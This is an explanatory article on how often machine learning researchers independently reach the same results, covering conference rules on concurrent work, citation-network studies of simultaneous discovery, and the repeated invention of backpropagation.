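# Concurrent and Duplicated Discoveries in Machine Learning and Alignment Research

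## What counts as the same discovery made independently?

Researchers sometimes reach the same result without taking it from one another. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy lists the textbook examples: Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection. Such pairs also occur in machine learning, which builds programs that learn from data, and in alignment research, a younger field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The gap between the two discoveries ranges from days to decades. Clancy cautions that such lists show that duplication is possible, but not how common it is.

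### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer computes $h = f(Wx + b)$. It multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$, adds a list of further weights $b$, and applies a simple function $f$ to each resulting number, for instance replacing every negative number with zero. The list $h$ is then the input to the next layer. The network computes the numbers in $h$, called activations, anew for each input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

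One can treat a list of 1,000 activations as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside networks, and much of their work is looking for directions in such spaces that match something a person would recognise, such as the input being in French.

An untrained network has random weights and produces rubbish. To train it, researchers choose a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Moving every weight a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss slightly:

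$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times on fresh examples. Nobody writes the finished network's behaviour by hand, so researchers have to discover much of it by experiment. The field's results therefore include measurements and surprising findings about trained networks, as well as methods and theorems.

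Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each one. Its attention layers score how relevant other tokens are to a given token, turn the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mix information from those tokens into the given token's list in those proportions. Other layers then process each token's list separately. At the end, the network converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text (pretraining), then train it further on smaller, chosen data to shape its behaviour (fine-tuning).

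### How results become public

Most results in the field first appear as preprints, papers posted before peer review. They usually go on the server arXiv, which dates every version. The main peer-reviewed outlets are large conferences rather than journals. One of them, the International Conference on Learning Representations, received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting (ICLR, 2026). No researcher can read more than a small fraction of these, so researchers can easily miss work that duplicates their own, even when it is public.

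Conferences are also slow by the standards of the field. The timetable for ICLR's 2027 meeting sets the submission deadline for 16 September 2026, the release of reviews for 29 October and decisions for 9 December, after which the conference reveals the authors' names. Authors who want to claim the work publicly before then have to post a preprint, which the rules allow. ICLR keeps rejected and withdrawn submissions public, while NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, publishes a rejected paper only if its authors opt in, so a duplicate rejected there may leave no public trace.

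Companies announce some results in technical reports and blog posts, at a time that suits them, and may leave out how the method works. Alignment researchers also post findings on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and some of those findings never become papers.

### Duplicates, singletons and lags

The subject's vocabulary comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1961), who in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* called discoveries made only once "singletons" and those that several scientists make independently "multiples". He hypothesized that all discoveries are in principle multiples, even those that look like singletons (the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* reproduces the passage).

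A *duplicated result* is one whose core idea at least two groups reached without taking it from each other. A *singleton* is a result that, as far as anyone knows, only one group reached. Some apparent singletons may be duplicated results, because a group that is *scooped* (finds its own result in someone else's preprint) may drop the project and leave no record of it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also pointed out that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others were working on the same problem and hadn't solved it.

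A duplicated result is a *concurrent discovery* if its versions appeared before either group could have built on the other's publication. It is a *rediscovery* if a later group found it without knowing of an earlier publication, as happened with backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing the gradient. Merton explained that rediscovery happens because the first announcement gets lost among other scientific publications, so someone has to announce the result again.

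When two papers appear a few months apart, it can be hard to tell whether the second was independent or borrowed from the first. A team can read about a small experiment in January and publish its own version in March, but it could hardly do the same with a training run that takes half a year to plan and pay for. The same gap may therefore rule out borrowing for a large training run but not for a small experiment.

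A *follow-up* knowingly builds on or reproduces an earlier result, so it is not a duplicate, however closely the two papers resemble each other. A successful replication is good evidence that a finding is true, but no evidence that the second group would have found it unprompted.

The *lag* is the time between the first public versions of two duplicates. It measures publication, which can trail the discovery by months, especially at a company. Authors can also post a thin preprint early and add the substance later, a practice called "flag planting", so it makes sense to date a preprint from the first version that contains the core idea. Concern about flag planting led the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) to restrict updates to preprints around the submission deadline, under anonymity rules that it dropped for papers submitted from January 2024.

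### How similar, and how independent

Whether two results are the same depends on how much detail the description includes. Thousands of papers fit the description "trains a network with gradients", but no two would match if the description included every setting. Three levels of sameness are enough for most purposes.

The closest pairs have *identical mathematics*. Renaming the symbols, perhaps with a line or two of algebra, turns one group's equations into the other's. Looser pairs have the *same mechanism* with different details. For example, two groups might both change a model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers to its activations, but compute that list in different ways. The loosest pairs have the *same aim only*. One group might make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with fewer digits, and another by deleting some of the weights. These methods are competitors, and too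 different to usefully call a duplicated result, except in the rare case where posing the problem was itself the contribution. For borderline pairs, it helps to ask whether a competent reader of one paper could carry out the other group's method without a further idea.

Deciding whether two papers made the same discovery takes judgement, which is impractical for millions of papers. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, instead applied a citation-based rule to more than 40 million journal articles. A new paper displaces an older one that it drew on when later authors cite the new paper and stop citing the old. If two papers independently displace the same reference, Li and colleagues count them as a multiple discovery because they serve the same function. This is a reasonable proxy for a survey of all science, but two quite different methods can make the same predecessor obsolete,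 so some of the pairs it identifies may share only an aim.

Independence is harder to grade than sameness because it depends on what people knew and when. The strongest grade is *no contact*, where neither group knew of the other's work and no particular recent paper or tool prompted both. A weaker grade is *common source*, where both groups started from the same earlier paper, open question, tool or model. For example, two teams that download the same open model and read the same complaint about it will quite likely try the same fix. The result is still a duplicate, because neither team took the fix from the other. But it is weaker evidence that the idea was bound to turn up, because without the source perhaps neither team would have found it.

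The remaining grade is *late knowledge*, where a group learned of the other's work after it had the core idea but before it published. This happened with inoculation prompting, a method that asks a model for a bad behaviour during training so that the model does not pick it up as a general habit. The origin of the idea is still independent, but late knowledge can affect the name, the choice of experiments and above all the release date. Groups that know of each other may agree to publish together, which sometimes explains a lag of zero. A pair can also have both a common source and late knowledge, and then both need stating.

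Ideas can spread through peer review, because the best-qualified reviewer of an unpublished paper is often someone working on the same thing. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to use ideas from a submission until it is public and its authors have given permission. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for ACL's conferences, advises reviewers to step aside when a submission looks very close to work they are about to submit. It is unclear how well reviewers follow these rules.

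### What conferences count as contemporaneous

Conferences need their own working definition because a reviewer who finds a near-identical paper must decide whether to hold it against the submission. The 2026 NeurIPS and ICLR rules and ACL's standing policy all excuse authors from some comparisons with very recent work, but they differ on how recent the work must be and whether a preprint counts.

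| Conference | Contemporaneous work | Preprints | What authors still owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 | Same rule as for published papers | Citation and discussion; experimental comparison where feasible |
| ICLR 2026 | Peer-reviewed papers published on or after 24 July 2025, two months before the deadline | No duty to compare with work that is only on arXiv, whatever its age | Nothing binding; strong encouragement to cite related work they know of |
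| ACL | Papers that appeared less than three months before the deadline | Same window for comparison; more leniency over missed citations | Citation and discussion where feasible |

The cut-offs are conventions that change over time. A year earlier ICLR told reviewers that the window was four months, but the dates it gave as an illustration, 1 July and 1 October 2024, are three months apart. ACL's own documents are not fully consistent either. Under its policy, authors should in principle cite all relevant prior work, however it appeared. But ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to treat a missing reference as a real fault only if the work was properly published, not just posted on arXiv, at least three months before the deadline.

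Suppose one group posts a method on arXiv and never submits it anywhere else, and a second group submits the same method to a conference a year later. Conference policies would treat the second group differently, even though what it knew is the same in each case. Under a NeurIPS-style rule, the preprint is prior work and can be grounds for rejecting the submission. Under ICLR's 2026 rule, the second group does not have to compare its method with the preprint. Under ACL's policy, the preprint is too old to be contemporaneous, but reviewers should give the second group the benefit of the doubt if few people had cited it.

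So the rules determine what reviewers may fairly demand of authors, but they do little to establish whether a discovery was independent. A few weeks is long enough to copy a simple idea, so a paper that did so could fall inside any of these windows. Evidently for this reason, NeurIPS counts any paper that influenced a submission as prior work regardless of date, and it gives submissions that closely resemble contemporaneous work extra scrutiny for plagiarism. ACL also requires authors to credit whatever influenced them. Both requirements depend heavily on the authors' honesty. Conversely, a paper outside the window may still be an innocent rediscovery.

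When a paper calls a rival "concurrent work", that is the authors' own account. It deserves some credence, since the rival group will probably read it and can object. A dated record from before the rival's publication, such as a code history, thesis draft or conference submission, is better evidence. ICLR's public archive has such a record for every paper still under submission after the deadline, including rejected ones.

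## How often do machine learning groups reach the same result at the same time?

Nobody has a reliable figure for machine learning. Estimates for other fields, several of which Clancy reviews, differ more than a hundredfold depending on the method of counting. In 1966 Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences whether anyone had beaten them to a result. Of these, 63% said it had happened at least once in their career, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the second figure implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. Hill and Stein (2020) estimated 2.9% for protein structures. Their data are unusually good because structural biologists deposit nearly every finished structure in a shared database, usually in confidence, before they publish, so competing teams each leave a dated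 record even when one publishes first.

Other methods give far lower numbers. Until 2013 the US patent office ruled on rival claims to the same invention, and its 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014 amount to about 0.02% of successful patent applications from roughly that period. Bikard (2020) searched for biomedical papers that later authors often cite side by side, and found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers. Clancy points out that this method detects a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of several citing papers is available, so it could miss many duplicates.

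Machine learning has no confidential deposit of finished results, and the most direct attempt to count its duplicates also starts from citations.

### Finding twins in a citation network

The method comes from Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. The final version by Kim and colleagues appeared in the journal *Science Advances* in 2026. Their main aim was to measure how far a paper redirects its field. The usual measure is the disruption index:

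$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_j$ is the number that cite both, and $n_k$ is the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1.

The index can be badly misleading when two groups make the same discovery and one cites the other. In 1964 François Englert and Robert Brout proposed a mechanism that gives elementary particles their mass, and Peter Higgs published his own version weeks later. Higgs's paper cites theirs, so every later paper that cites both counts towards $n_j$ for Higgs, as if he had merely developed their idea. *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, the project page of Kim and colleagues, gives Englert and Brout's paper an index of 0.15, in the top 2.8% of papers, and Higgs's an index of −0.27, in the bottom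 0.1%.

Kim and colleagues instead use the whole citation network. A program starts at a paper, follows citation links at random, and records the papers it visits. It does this many times from every paper. Papers with related ancestors or descendants tend to appear near each other on these walks, even if neither cites the other.

The program then gives each paper $i$ two vectors (lists of numbers), a past vector $p_i$ and a future vector $f_i$. Training adjusts the vectors until a paper's future vector predicts which later papers lie within a few steps of it on the walks. The predicted probability of finding a later paper $k$ there is

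$$\Pr(k \mid i) = \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot p_k)}{\sum_j \exp(f_i \cdot p_j)}$$

This is high when $f_i$ and $p_k$ point in similar directions. Going the other way, a paper's past vector learns to predict the future vectors of its ancestors. After training, $f_i$ points roughly in the average direction of the past vectors of its descendants:

$$f_i \to \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{k \in S_i} p_k$$

where $S_i$ is the set of papers that descend from paper $i$ within a few citation steps. The future vector thus summarises what the paper's successors built on. The new measure of disruptiveness is $1 - \cos(f_i, p_i)$, where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. By this measure Englert and Brout's paper and Higgs's both score 0.96.

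Researchers can also use the same vectors to look for pairs of papers that made the same discovery. Two such papers should have the same kind of successors, so their future vectors should be nearly identical. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that this holds whether or not the two papers cite each other.

Kim and colleagues found 18,417 pairs of papers from the same year whose future vectors were nearest neighbours. They examined 80 papers by hand, all with more than 300 citations, and judged 64 of them to be simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those 64 cases, the same authors had written both papers. In the other 34, or 42.5% of the sample of 80, separate groups made the discovery. Kim and colleagues recognised these 34 from explicit references to the other group's paper. The preprint describes a search of American Physical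 Society papers, but the project page describes 80 pairs and a search of the Web of Science, a much larger database.

The project's notion of simultaneity is loose. Its page lists a 1964 paper by Hohenberg and Kohn and a 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham as a famous pair, though Walter Kohn co-wrote both. It also pairs Steven Weinberg's 1967 model of leptons with a paper that Sheldon Glashow published six years earlier. Similar future vectors show that two papers had similar consequences, which can also happen when one paper completes the other.

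The 42.5% is also the search's success rate among very famous papers. It is a poor guide to how many physics papers have a duplicate, because nobody checked the thousands of less-cited candidates or looked for duplicates that the search had missed.

### The count at ICLR

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the method to 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, including rejected ones. Huang took reference lists from the database Semantic Scholar, which had a record for 77.1% of the papers, and kept only citations from one ICLR submission to another. This network was dense enough to give 22,302 papers a future vector. Huang then collected every same-year pair whose future vectors had a cosine of at least 0.9, and filtered them:

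| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year, cosine of at least 0.9 | 483,809 |
| No shared author | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers belong to a recognised topic | 162 |
| Both papers belong to the same topic | 4 |

A program created the topics by grouping the papers into 113 clusters based on the wording of their titles and abstracts. It left a third of all papers unassigned, and the fourth filter removes any pair that includes an unassigned paper.

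The citation filter removes more than 99.9% of the pairs that reach it. Most ICLR papers have no citations from other ICLR papers, so the method has little data on them and often gives unrelated papers nearly identical vectors. One of the closest pairs in the raw pool, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, is a paper on representing networks with taxonomies and a paper on least-squares regression.

Where Kim and colleagues had read papers, Huang used an automatic check with two conditions. Neither paper may cite the other, and the papers that cite both must make up at least 20% of those that cite the less-cited one. Of the 80 closest pairs among the 162, 61 passed, or 76.25%. In the raw pool of 483,809 pairs, only 975 passed, or 0.20%. Huang concluded that simultaneous discoveries are an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics, and offered three possible explanations:

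- Preprints spread ideas long before conference deadlines, so what would have been a parallel discovery in a slower field becomes a later paper that cites an earlier one.
- Nine years of ICLR cover three to five generations of research topics, which gives any simultaneous idea time to settle into a citation hierarchy before both papers reach a conference.
- Papers often look alike because they target the same benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods), and so have converged on a predecessor rather than made a discovery independently.

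### Does the ICLR count support its conclusion?

The 80% figure for physics and the 0.20% figure for ICLR measure different things. The physics figure is the share of famous, hand-picked papers that human readers accepted. The 0.20% is the share of a raw pool that passed an automatic check, and nearly all the pairs in that pool had too few citations for anyone to judge. The closest ICLR counterpart to the physics figure is 76.25%, which is only slightly lower.

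The 76.25% pass rate isn't strong evidence of duplication either. The topic model put both papers in the same topic for only one of the top 80 pairs, so at least 60 of the 61 pairs that passed were split between topics. Topic boundaries are rough, so this could happen to some real twins, but it would be odd if it happened to nearly all of them. The check is also easy to pass. If the less-cited paper has five citations or fewer, a single later paper that cites both is enough to reach 20%, even if it cites one for its dataset and the other for its training method.

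The only same-topic pair in the top 80 is two robotics papers from 2023, which Huang calls the first simultaneous discovery at ICLR that the procedure confirmed. One is about how a robot can learn the key measurements that decide whether an object will fit somewhere. The other offers a set of simulated tasks for testing whether robot hands handle objects safely. Both involve robots manipulating objects, but they don't seem to share an aim, and a reader of one would need many more ideas to reproduce the other. They are almost certainly not a duplicated result, so the study may not have convincingly identified any duplicates.

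That is not very informative, because the procedure's rule against direct citations excludes many of the best-documented duplicates. Authors who learn of a rival paper before their own final version are expected to cite it, and ICLR lets them revise their papers during review. Such a citation looks just like one from a follow-up paper. Kim and colleagues identified their 34 independent cases from this kind of reference, so Huang's rule would probably have excluded most or all of them. The rule against shared authors would have removed the other 30. The ICLR procedure might therefore have confirmed no simultaneous discoveries in physics either.

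The rule also misses known twin papers at ICLR. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) and *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) introduced the same smooth approximation to a random choice between categories, and both appeared at ICLR 2017. The rule misses this pair because Jang and colleagues cite the other paper and call its discovery independent. The three papers on flow matching, a method for generating images and other data, appeared together at ICLR 2023, and the rule would miss any two of them if one cited the other as concurrent work.

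Huang's raw pool contains 562 pairs in which one paper directly cites the other. Some are surely follow-ups, but the papers in each pair came out in the same year and have very similar descendants, so these pairs would have been a sensible place to start reading by hand.

Several kinds of duplicate never enter the pool. If one group submits to ICLR and the other to NeurIPS, the network contains only one of the papers. The papers missing from Semantic Scholar are mostly rejected submissions that never went on arXiv, and a paper could plausibly be rejected because someone else has just published its result. Huang found that 71.2% of rejected ICLR submissions never reappeared on arXiv or in another indexed venue. Some duplicates never reach a conference because the scooped group gives up.

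The vectors are also unstable. When Huang retrained them with fewer walks in a different order, the new ranking of papers by disruptiveness barely correlated with the old one (−0.145 on average). The same vectors determine which papers count as close, so another run might well have produced a different set of 162 pairs.

Of Huang's three explanations, the one about preprints is the most plausible. Preprints may prevent duplication, because a group that sees its idea in print can stop or build on it instead. Or they may only make duplication harder to detect, because two groups that have already done the work read each other's preprints and add citations. The ICLR data can't show which is true. The explanation about citation hierarchies has the same ambiguity, while the one about shared benchmarks mainly explains why similar-looking papers may not be duplicates.

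### Why similar text is poor evidence

In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) looked for papers that resemble each other instead of relying on citations. They examined more than 26,000 papers from eight fields, including machine learning. For each field and year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the preceding five years. They split every paper into overlapping 160-word passages and used a language model to turn each passage into a vector. Two passages matched if their vectors were close and the passages shared at least six distinctive terms but no run of five identical words. The researchers excluded pairs of papers with a shared author.

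From 2015 to 2020, matching passages made up a steady 0.432% of the average paper. By 2025 this had risen to 1.343%, and a quarter of papers contained at least one match. Doron-Arad and Mossel found a citation link for only 5.3% of the matched pairs. A separate check of arXiv papers on machine learning and language showed a similar rise, from about 0.12% to 0.34%, although the pool of earlier papers used in that check also grew.

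Most matching passages don't make the same point, so a rise in uncited resemblance doesn't necessarily mean a rise in independent rediscovery. Doron-Arad and Mossel had one language model summarise each passage in at most 20 words and another compare the summaries. The second model classified 614 of 9,943 pairs as expressing essentially the same idea. These pairs became more common, with 155 in the first six years and 459 in the last five. But the shared idea may be background that hundreds of papers repeat, and Doron-Arad and Mossel say their method doesn't assess a paper's main contribution. They consider AI writing tools a plausible cause of the rise in resemblance, since these tools spread conventional phrasing, but they don't claim to have shown this.

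Their design is also poorly suited to finding concurrent discoveries. They compared each paper only with papers from earlier calendar years, so two groups that published the same method in the same month would never have been paired. Most of the pairs they could find were published far enough apart that the later group could have read the earlier paper.

Very close resemblance is, if anything, evidence against independence. Two groups with the same idea normally choose their own notation, experiments and order of presentation, and their measurements differ at least slightly. Two papers whose results agree to the last decimal place probably have a common origin.

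*AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) looked for authors who had submitted essentially the same paper twice, either both times to AAAI or once to AAAI and once to one of nine other venues. They rejected 141 of the 22,423 papers under review for this reason. They believe the true number of violations was much higher, because they had no time to read every suspicious pair.

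Some duplicate submissions were exact copies, which were easy to find. Others were "obfuscated duplicates", Wagstaff and colleagues' term for papers that present the same solution in different words, often with identical results and a new name for the algorithm. They also describe "alternative universe" submissions, in which authors submit two slightly different solutions to the same problem, tested on the same data, and neither paper mentions the other. With the authors' names removed, either kind could easily pass for a concurrent discovery. Wagstaff and colleagues suspect that generative AI has contributed to the growth in dual submissions, since it can rewrite a paper in seconds. If so, counts of duplicates that rely on comparing text will become less reliable.

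Their search mostly covered pairs with a shared author, which can't be independent. For comparison, they also had the language model GPT-5 read 18,250 pairs of AAAI submissions with no shared author, chosen for their similar titles and abstracts. It rated 37 pairs as having extensive overlap and four as clear plagiarism. The organisers checked three of those four and rejected papers in all three cases.

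The other 18,209 pairs scored lower, but some could still be concurrent discoveries. The organisers asked GPT-5 whether the authors were trying to game the system, and the top scores required signs of coordination or copying. So two honest groups that had the same idea and wrote it up separately might score no higher than two groups that worked on the same topic. To count concurrent discoveries, experts would have to read a sample of such pairs and judge whether the core idea is the same. AAAI's submissions are confidential, but outsiders could do this with ICLR's public archive.

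## Why was backpropagation worked out so many times?

At least half a dozen people or groups worked out backpropagation, a way of computing gradients, between about 1960 and 1987, in fields as far apart as control engineering and political forecasting. Several of them have described how they did it, and historians have also studied the discoveries closely.

### How the procedure works

A network with one input and two weights is enough to show the steps. It multiplies the input $x$ by a weight $w_1$ to get $a$. If $a$ is negative it replaces it with zero, and the result is $h$. It then multiplies $h$ by a second weight $w_2$ to get the output $y$. The loss $L$ is half the squared difference between $y$ and a target $t$. With $x = 2$, $w_1 = 3$, $w_2 = 0.5$ and $t = 1$, the forward pass gives

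$$a = 3 \times 2 = 6, \quad h = 6, \quad y = 0.5 \times 6 = 3, \quad L = \tfrac{1}{2}(3-1)^2 = 2$$

The backward pass starts at the loss $L$ and works towards the input. At each number, it uses the chain rule of calculus to compute how fast $L$ changes as that number increases. For example, if $L$ changes twice as fast as $y$, and $y$ changes six times as fast as $w_2$, then $L$ changes twelve times as fast as $w_2$.

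| Derivative | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\partial L/\partial y$ | $y - t = 3 - 1$ | 2 |
| $\partial L/\partial w_2$ | $\partial L/\partial y \times h = 2 \times 6$ | 12 |
| $\partial L/\partial h$ | $\partial L/\partial y \times w_2 = 2 \times 0.5$ | 1 |
| $\partial L/\partial a$ | $\partial L/\partial h \times 1$, since $h$ rises exactly as fast as a positive $a$ | 1 |
| $\partial L/\partial w_1$ | $\partial L/\partial a \times x = 1 \times 2$ | 2 |

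The gradient is 2 for $w_1$ and 12 for $w_2$. A training step of size 0.01 moves the weights to 2.98 and 0.38, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.80.

Anyone could estimate the same two derivatives without calculus, by nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network. But that takes an extra forward pass for every weight, so a network with a million weights would need a million extra passes for a single training step. The backward pass avoids this by reusing its results. It computes $\partial L/\partial y$ once, and the derivatives for both weights build on it. In a larger network, where one number may feed into several others, the general rule is

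$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} \, \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial u_j}$$

where the sum runs over the numbers $u_i$ that the network computes directly from $u_j$. Each connection enters the calculation once, however many weights lie further back.

The rule works for any calculation made of simple differentiable steps, and numerical analysts call it the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) report in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that computing the whole gradient takes less than six times as many operations as the original calculation, and typically two to three times as many, regardless of the number of inputs. In their test on a physics formula with 50 variables, the reverse mode took about twice as long as the formula itself, while nudging each input in turn took about 29 times as long.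 The reverse mode needs more memory, because the backward pass uses the intermediate numbers from the forward pass.

### Control theory and rounding errors

Around 1960, control theorists wanted to compute the best way to steer a system over time, such as an aircraft along its flight path. A small change to the controls alters the aircraft's position and speed a moment later, which in turn affects every later moment of the flight. Henry Kelley (1960) and Arthur Bryson (1961) calculated the effect on the final outcome by working backwards from the end of the flight. Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation in 1962 so that it needed only the chain rule, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber notes in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). This method is backpropagation if each moment of the flight is treated as a layer and each control setting as a weight.

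Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, points out two limitations of the control methods. They passed derivatives only from one stage to the stage before it, so they didn't handle direct links across several stages, and they didn't save work when most of the possible links were missing. Neither limitation matters much for a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio (2000) derived backpropagation for such networks as a simplified version of the Kelley-Bryson formula. The control theorists mainly lacked the application, since they were optimising trajectories, not training a network to generalise from examples.

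Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, was working on a different problem, rounding error. A computer rounds the result of nearly every arithmetic step, and he wanted to know how much each error affects the final answer. The derivative of the answer with respect to each intermediate number measures this, and the backward pass computes those derivatives. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, reports that the idea came to Linnainmaa in a Copenhagen park in 1970. His master's thesis from that year covers arbitrary calculations, including those with links that skip stages, and contains working code.

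But the thesis was in Finnish, and he published some of the results in English only in 1976. He didn't present the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it attracted little attention until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. He also didn't mention neural networks, as Schmidhuber acknowledges in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013).

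Linnainmaa may not have been the first with the general method either. Griewank says a chemical engineer named Ostrowski was using it about five years earlier, though Ostrowski published it in 1971.

### Werbos and the neural network researchers

Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation as a Harvard doctoral student who wanted a mathematical model of intelligence. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* takes Werbos's account from a 1993 interview. Werbos recalled starting from Freud's idea that emotional energy flows backwards along associations and translating it into derivatives. By about 1971 he had a way to train networks with several layers. His committee was sceptical and later called the work too simple for a Harvard PhD. He eventually used the method to fit a political scientist's model of nationalism, and finished his thesis in 1974.

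Researchers disagree about how much of backpropagation Werbos's thesis contains. Werbos says in *Using Adaptive Dynamic Programming to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence* that it included the proof and many applications to systems other than neural networks. Baydin and colleagues credit it with a formal version for variables arranged in order of dependency. Schmidhuber argues in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that it lacked Linnainmaa's efficient form, and he dates the first application to neural networks to a 1982 paper by Werbos.

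The psychologist David Rumelhart worked out backpropagation in 1981 or 1982, starting from earlier neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt had tried in 1962 to send error signals back to a hidden layer (one between input and output), but used ad hoc rules. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had a sound rule for training a single layer. In a 1995 interview that Liu quotes, Rumelhart recalled extending their rule by pretending that all the layers were linear, training the network, and then putting smooth curves back in. He recognised the result as gradient descent only afterwards.

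David Rumelhart told Geoffrey Hinton about backpropagation, and Hinton at first argued that it wouldn't work. They came back to it around 1984 and, with Ronald Williams, published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* in *Nature* in 1986. David Parker and Yann LeCun had each published a version in 1985.

| Discoverer | Sameness with the 1986 procedure | Independence |
|---|---|---|
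| Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus, 1960–62 | Identical mathematics for plain layered networks | Best counted as one discovery, since they shared a field and built on each other's formulas |
| Linnainmaa, 1970 | Identical mathematics, for any calculation | No known contact with the others |
| Werbos, 1974 and 1982 | Identical mathematics by 1982, disputed for 1974 | Probably no contact, but control theory is a possible common source |
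| Parker, 1985 | Identical mathematics | A reinvention, according to Baydin and colleagues |
| LeCun, 1985 | Same mechanism in an alternative form | Probably independent, on thinner evidence |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | The reference version | No knowledge of earlier versions, by Rumelhart's and Hinton's accounts |

Werbos is the hardest to grade. He had studied some control theory, and one of the sceptics on his committee was Larry Ho, who had written a standard textbook with Bryson that contains the control version, so Werbos had an obvious route to the idea. But Ho apparently didn't recognise the proposal from his own book, so Werbos probably hadn't presented it that way. The thesis is a dated record, but the 1971 date comes from his recollection two decades later.

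Parker and LeCun could not have copied backpropagation from the *Nature* paper, which came later, but they could have heard about it by word of mouth, since Rumelhart had been showing colleagues the method for a few years. Baydin and colleagues report that Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery, and that few people appreciated Werbos's work until Parker found it. Rumelhart counted at least three independent discoveries.

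### Who deserves the credit?

The *Nature* paper introduced backpropagation as "a new learning procedure", although it was not new. Schmidhuber has argued for years that Linnainmaa deserves credit for the method and Werbos for applying it to neural networks. He says that inventors should get credit for inventing and popularisers for popularising, and that anyone who reinvents something must say so on learning of the earlier work. He objected when the 2019 Honda Prize credited Hinton with creating backpropagation, and he complains that some of those who republished the method in the 1980s failed to cite its inventors even in later surveys.

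Hinton replied in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, according to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020). He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the group had missed the earlier inventors because it didn't know the history. He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and he said this was what made it popular. An internal representation is the pattern of activations in a hidden layer, which nobody specifies in advance. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton said that these representations were what interested psychologists, and eventually AI researchers.

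Hinton and Schmidhuber largely agree on the main facts. Hinton concedes that he did not invent backpropagation, and Schmidhuber writes in his own history that the 1986 experiments demonstrated useful representations in hidden layers. Their claims are about two different results, the algorithm itself, which was invented several times, and an experimental finding about what trained networks learn.

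Even the 1986 paper's demonstration may have a precursor. Schmidhuber says that Shun'ichi Amari trained a multilayer network by a less efficient gradient method in 1967, and that it also learned useful representations. Rumelhart believed that Amari had found backpropagation but thought he "didn't do anything with it". If Schmidhuber is right about Amari's experiments, the 1986 paper's advantage was its clearer and more varied examples, for which priority is harder to assign.

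Hinton's ignorance of the history excuses the omissions of 1986, but it does not answer Schmidhuber's complaint about later surveys. Schmidhuber's *Critique* concerns a 2015 review that Hinton wrote with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and the earlier work was publicly known by then.

The argument resumed when Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Werbos's priority and attributed his obscurity to poor marketing. Liu goes further and calls Werbos the originator, on the grounds that neural network researchers quickly took up the method after he published it. That quick uptake is doubtful, because Rumelhart said he had no idea that Werbos had worked on it, and Rumelhart's version was the one that spread.

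### Why the lags were years

The publication dates make some of the gaps between discoveries look longer than they were. Linnainmaa had the method in 1970, and Werbos had it about a year later, if he remembered correctly. But Werbos's neural network version took another decade to appear. He blamed sceptical professors, page limits and government employers who found his applications too sensitive to publish. Rumelhart's group also waited several years to publish. Still, the *Nature* paper came 26 years after Kelley's paper and 16 years after Linnainmaa's thesis, and publishing delays alone can't explain gaps that long.

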